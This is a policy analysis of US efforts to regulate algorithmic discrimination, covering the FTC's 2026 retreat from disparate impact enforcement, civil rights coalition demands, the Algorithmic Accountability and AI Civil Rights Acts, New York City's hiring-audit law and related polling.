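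In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) that this could apply even when the company is trying to comply with discrimination law. A company that found a disparity and adjusted its model without disclosing it might then be at risk for doing what the coalition wants. Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to Khan, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the legal theory is narrower than the rhetoric, because a company could avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what it had done.

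The proposal has put some of the coalition's allies in an awkward position. The digital rights group EFF and two other signers of the 2023 letter filed comments arguing that the proposal exceeds the FTC's authority under a section of the FTC Act that they had urged it to use broadly (EFF, 2026). The two positions are consistent, since the new proposal concerns deception and speech, but the episode shows the risk of encouraging an agency to interpret its powers broadly.

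The most direct reversal came in August 2026, with the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The commissioners adopted Phillips's arguments and ruled out all discrimination claims under the unfairness power and disparate impact claims under any law. They said they would still pursue intentional discrimination in lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The FTC also agreed to modify Passport's obligations under its settlement. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the agency will no longer monitor or enforce the obligations it dropped.

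Passing the Algorithmic Accountability Act would not fully solve this problem, because the FTC would write the regulations. The Act would require companies to report how their systems perform by race and sex, but the FTC's current leaders call race-based analysis of outcomes "pernicious". Their August statement also criticizes inferring race from names and addresses, which companies without demographic data might need to do, and lists the 0.8 threshold for pass rates among "suspect methodologies". The leaders could not lawfully ignore the Act, but they could write weak regulations and bring few cases. State attorneys general could still sue under the Act, though they would be enforcing the FTC's regulations.

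A new regulator might not be safer, since a president could appoint leaders who opposed its mission. The August statement is not binding, so a future commission could abandon it and return to the coalition's view. But companies would have little reason to build expensive testing programs around a rule that might last only until a new president takes office.

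## What does the coalition think assessments alone leave undone?

The Leadership Conference thinks that companies should also be liable when their systems discriminate and that the people harmed should be able to sue. It wants independent auditors to check the systems and Congress to leave stricter state laws in place. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would leave those state laws in place but would not make the other changes.

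### The July 2026 letter

The coalition made these demands in its July 2026 letter to the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy.

One of the Leadership Conference's examples suggests why the bias audits it wants should be independent, though the group didn't explain this itself. An employer might train a screening tool to treat applicants as qualified when they resemble past hires, most of whom were white. If the employer tests the tool against the same definition of "qualified", the tool will look accurate. An outside auditor is more likely than the employer to question that definition.

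The coalition also wants Congress to write disparate impact liability into law for both the developers of AI systems and the companies that use them. If victims had to prove intent, it argues, companies would have a "perverse incentive" to remain ignorant of what their systems do. Nobody can show that a company knew about a problem it never tested for. Under disparate impact law, the company is liable whether or not it knew, so it has a reason to test its systems.

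This argument is strongest against having no rules at all, because an assessment mandate would also force companies to look for problems. But a mandate doesn't make companies pay for a bad result. Under liability alone, a company may prefer not to test, because a plaintiff could later use the results against it. These weaknesses seem to me a better reason for wanting both a mandate and liability than the one in the letter.

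The coalition wants a private right of action, alongside enforcement by the FTC and state attorneys general, so that people have an "accessible path to recourse". The FTC's decision in August 2026 to stop bringing disparate impact cases makes this demand more urgent. The coalition opposes preemption because states are already trying to protect their residents, while Congress has not yet passed comparable protections.

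The table compares the letter with the Senate bill as the U.S. Congress published it.

| Demand | What the 2025 Act would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias testing | Requires it, as far as possible, for characteristics the company has data on | Partly met |
| Independent audits | Lists them as one optional form of consultation | Absent |
| Coverage of housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, insurance and public benefits | Names all but the last two | Partly met |
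| Disparate impact liability | Does not ban discriminatory results | Absent |
| FTC and state enforcement | Provides for both | Met |
| Private right of action | Does not create one | Absent |
| No preemption | Preserves state, tribal and local law | Met |
| Limits on collecting and keeping data | Makes companies document their practices, without setting limits | Partly met |

The FTC could fill part of the coverage gap by adding comparable services to those the Act covers. In its letter, the coalition also asks for money to retrain workers, which the Act does not address.

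These gaps come from comparing the two documents, and the coalition does not appear to have criticized the Act for any of them. The closest it has come is a remark about AB 331, an unsuccessful California bill that would have required risk assessments before some uses of AI and put some limits on biased systems. In its 2023 comments to the NTIA, The Leadership Conference complained that industry had opposed the bill "despite limitations in its scope and enforceability". It didn't say what the limitations were, and its main point was that companies' general support for regulation might not extend to actual bills.

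### Why the coalition puts so much weight on disparate impact

Bains expands on the argument about intent in *When Machines Discriminate*, a report the coalition published in January 2026. The report says that most developers don't set out to discriminate, and that their models are often secret or too complex for outsiders to understand. Under disparate impact law, regardless of intent, a system that disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it serves an important interest and no less discriminatory design would serve that interest.

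In a 2024 article for Brookings, a think tank, Chiraag Bains ranked disparate impact liability first among the options, ahead of disclosure and audit requirements.

The coalition's claim that intent is "nearly impossible to prove" is a little too strong. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case accusing the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An explicit rule like that is good evidence of intent, but a system that learns its own rules from data rarely leaves any. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, a chapter of Bains's report, describes Derek Mobley's suit against the software company Workday after its screening platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate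 impact claims proceed.

The same chapter contains probably the best example of an assessment that wasn't enough. Upstart, a lender that uses AI, appointed a civil rights law firm as an independent monitor after an advocacy group accused it of discrimination. The monitor found that Upstart's model did not use proxies for race but still approved Black applicants at lower rates. It also found alternative models with smaller disparities. Upstart improved its testing but declined to change the model, because the alternatives predicted repayment slightly less accurately. The monitor considered the loss of accuracy "so small as to not be meaningful" and thought a court would require the change, but it had no power to order it.

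The case also shows that a legal duty may have little effect until someone goes to court. Mary Louis, a Black renter with a housing voucher, sued after SafeRent's tenant-screening software gave her a low score, even though she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The software did not account for vouchers, which cover about 73% of the rent. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million and agreed to have third parties approved by the plaintiffs validate its future scores. The private suit thus produced the independent check that the coalition wants Congress to require.

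The federal government has moved the other way. Banks and Wu (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, describe an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump condemned disparate impact liability and told agencies to stop using it. That December, according to Bains, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact regulations without taking public comment.

An executive order can stop agencies from bringing cases, but it can't repeal a statute. Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote that liability into employment law. Fourteen state attorneys general made the same general point in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* and committed to enforcing the existing rules. But protection varies by field. Patients, for example, generally can't sue under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act over the disparate impact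 of a hospital's software, so the demand for a new federal law has practical importance.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* is the bill closest to the coalition's demands. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as S. 3308 in December 2025, and Yvette Clarke leads the House version. Every Senate sponsor except Markey also sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office lists the Leadership Conference as an endorser in *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). The coalition's president, Maya Wiley, said the bill would hold companies accountable and called for a "strong pro-civil rights federal standard".

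The central provision bans using or selling an algorithm in a way that causes a disparate impact in access to jobs, housing, credit and other important opportunities. A company must show that the practice causing the disparity is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Even then, the company loses if an alternative could serve that interest with less disparity. The bill keeps APRA's exceptions for self-testing and wider recruitment.

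The bill also requires evaluations before and after launch. Developers and users of an algorithm must each do a preliminary check of whether it could plausibly cause harm. If it could, they must hire an independent auditor for a full evaluation. Each year the user must check again and hire an auditor if it finds that harm has occurred. The company must send the full reports to the FTC within 30 days and publish a summary. The FTC would eventually publish the full reports without trade secrets and personal data.

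The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law slightly overstates this in *AI Civil Rights Act*, describing it as requiring independent audits of high-impact systems. The company itself decides whether harm is plausible, and if it finds none, it can skip the auditor, though it has to send its reasoning to the FTC.

In most respects the bill is broader than the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It has no minimum company size, and it covers insurance, government benefits, criminal justice and elections. It also gives the FTC authority over banks and nonprofits for this purpose, so it would cover a nonprofit hospital that used a biased health program. But like the House version of the Act, it might not cover a simple points formula unless the FTC chose to add it.

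The biggest change for the employer whose screener passes 30% of one group and 20% of another is that documenting the gap and trying to narrow it would no longer be enough. The gap would not automatically be illegal, since the employer could try to show that the screener was necessary for finding good workers. But if the vendor had another model that found equally good workers and passed 28% and 25%, continuing to use the first model would be unlawful.

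A state could also seek a penalty of $15,000 per violation or 4% of average annual revenue, whichever was greater. For this employer, with revenue of $80 million a year, 4% is $3.2 million. Rejected applicants could seek three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. If a court counted each of the 120 rejections in the second group as a violation, the minimum would be $1.8 million. That count might be too high, because the screener would have rejected 105 of them even at a 30% pass rate. The bill doesn't specify how courts should count violations.

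Applicants would also get notice that the employer was using the software, and the FTC would have to write rules on when applicants could opt out or appeal to a human. The bill would invalidate agreements that force them into arbitration. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) showed no action on the House version beyond referral to committee. The bill faces the same January deadline as the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

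### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, already requires independent audits of hiring software. As DCI Consulting explains in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must obtain a bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates that they use the software. The employer in the example would have to publish its ratio of 0.67, which the Algorithmic Accountability Act would not require, but the city's law would not make the employer fix the gap.

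Few employers seem to have posted anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). These are not true compliance rates, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. An employer that posts nothing might be breaking the law or might not use a covered tool, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

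The city has done a poor job of finding violations. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Applicants who don't know about the software are unlikely to complain.

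This is good evidence that disclosure requirements accomplish little without active enforcement, though it doesn't show whether audits reduce bias when companies do them. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would avoid part of the problem, because its broader definition would make it harder for employers to exempt themselves. But the FTC would still not know which of the companies that filed no report were required to file one.

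New York requires the independent audits that the coalition wants, but the requirement did little by itself. That is awkward for the coalition as well as for supporters of the Act. A private right of action might help, but applicants can't sue over software they don't know about, so notice probably matters as much as the right to sue.

### Cost, lawsuits and conflicting state rules

The bill-summary site congress.wiki (2025) lists the main objections to the AI Civil Rights Act, including the cost of audits and paperwork for small businesses, the risk of large damages, and years of uncertainty while the FTC writes rules. According to the site, companies could pass the costs on to consumers or leave the market.

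The coalition replies that fair rules build the trust that AI companies need. In 2023 The Leadership Conference argued that American technology companies had thrived under the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, despite predictions that it would stifle innovation. But the success of very large companies is weak evidence about small ones, and the AI Civil Rights Act applies to both. The Lawyers' Committee makes a better comparison when it points to civil rights laws, which already govern jobs and housing and haven't destroyed either market. Neither reply really addresses the size of the damages, which Congress could reduce without removing the right to sue.

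The biggest fight was over conflicting state rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. As Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues explain in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Supporters said the moratorium would prevent a patchwork of state laws, and they called for a federal standard instead.

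The coalition led a letter from more than 50 groups asking senators to remove the AI moratorium, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*. The groups argued that it would end state debates about algorithmic discrimination and eliminate existing protections. They cited laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require independent testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition. The Senate removed the moratorium by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump tried a different approach, ordering federal agencies to argue that existing law already overrides state AI rules.

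The patchwork objection has some merit, since a national employer may have to run different tests and send different notices in each state. It was a weak argument for the moratorium, because Congress had no comprehensive standard ready to replace the state laws. It would be a stronger argument against the coalition's current position that even a comprehensive federal law should not preempt any state laws. The coalition seems to have become more opposed to preemption since 2022, when it backed the ADPPA even though the bill would have overridden many state privacy laws.

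### Public support

The coalition released a poll with the July letter to show that the public agrees with it. Voss (2026), in *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias*, reports that 75% of adults favored making companies "prove that their AI systems do not discriminate" by race, gender or disability when they use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Support was 81% among Democrats and 72% among Republicans. Tables from The Leadership Conference show that 53% of all adults strongly favored this.

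Voss Research and Strategy surveyed 1,000 adults online from May 13 to 20, 2026, plus 400 more from smaller racial and ethnic groups, and weighted the results to match the population. It reports a margin of error of 3.1 points. But respondents came from a panel that people choose to join, so the margin doesn't capture every source of error. The memo also labels its results "split sampled", which suggests that some questions went to only part of the sample. For a question put to about 500 people, the margin would be closer to 4.4 points.

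The wording is a bigger problem, since few people will object to companies proving they don't discriminate when the question mentions no drawbacks. A University of Maryland survey is more convincing because it tested arguments for and against. It found that 74% favored requiring companies to disclose, on government request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions, even though a majority found the argument about government overreach convincing.

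Support in the coalition's poll fell to 66% for testing systems before companies use them, the proposal closest to an impact assessment. The published results include no questions about private lawsuits, disparate impact liability or preemption, the demands most likely to divide Congress.
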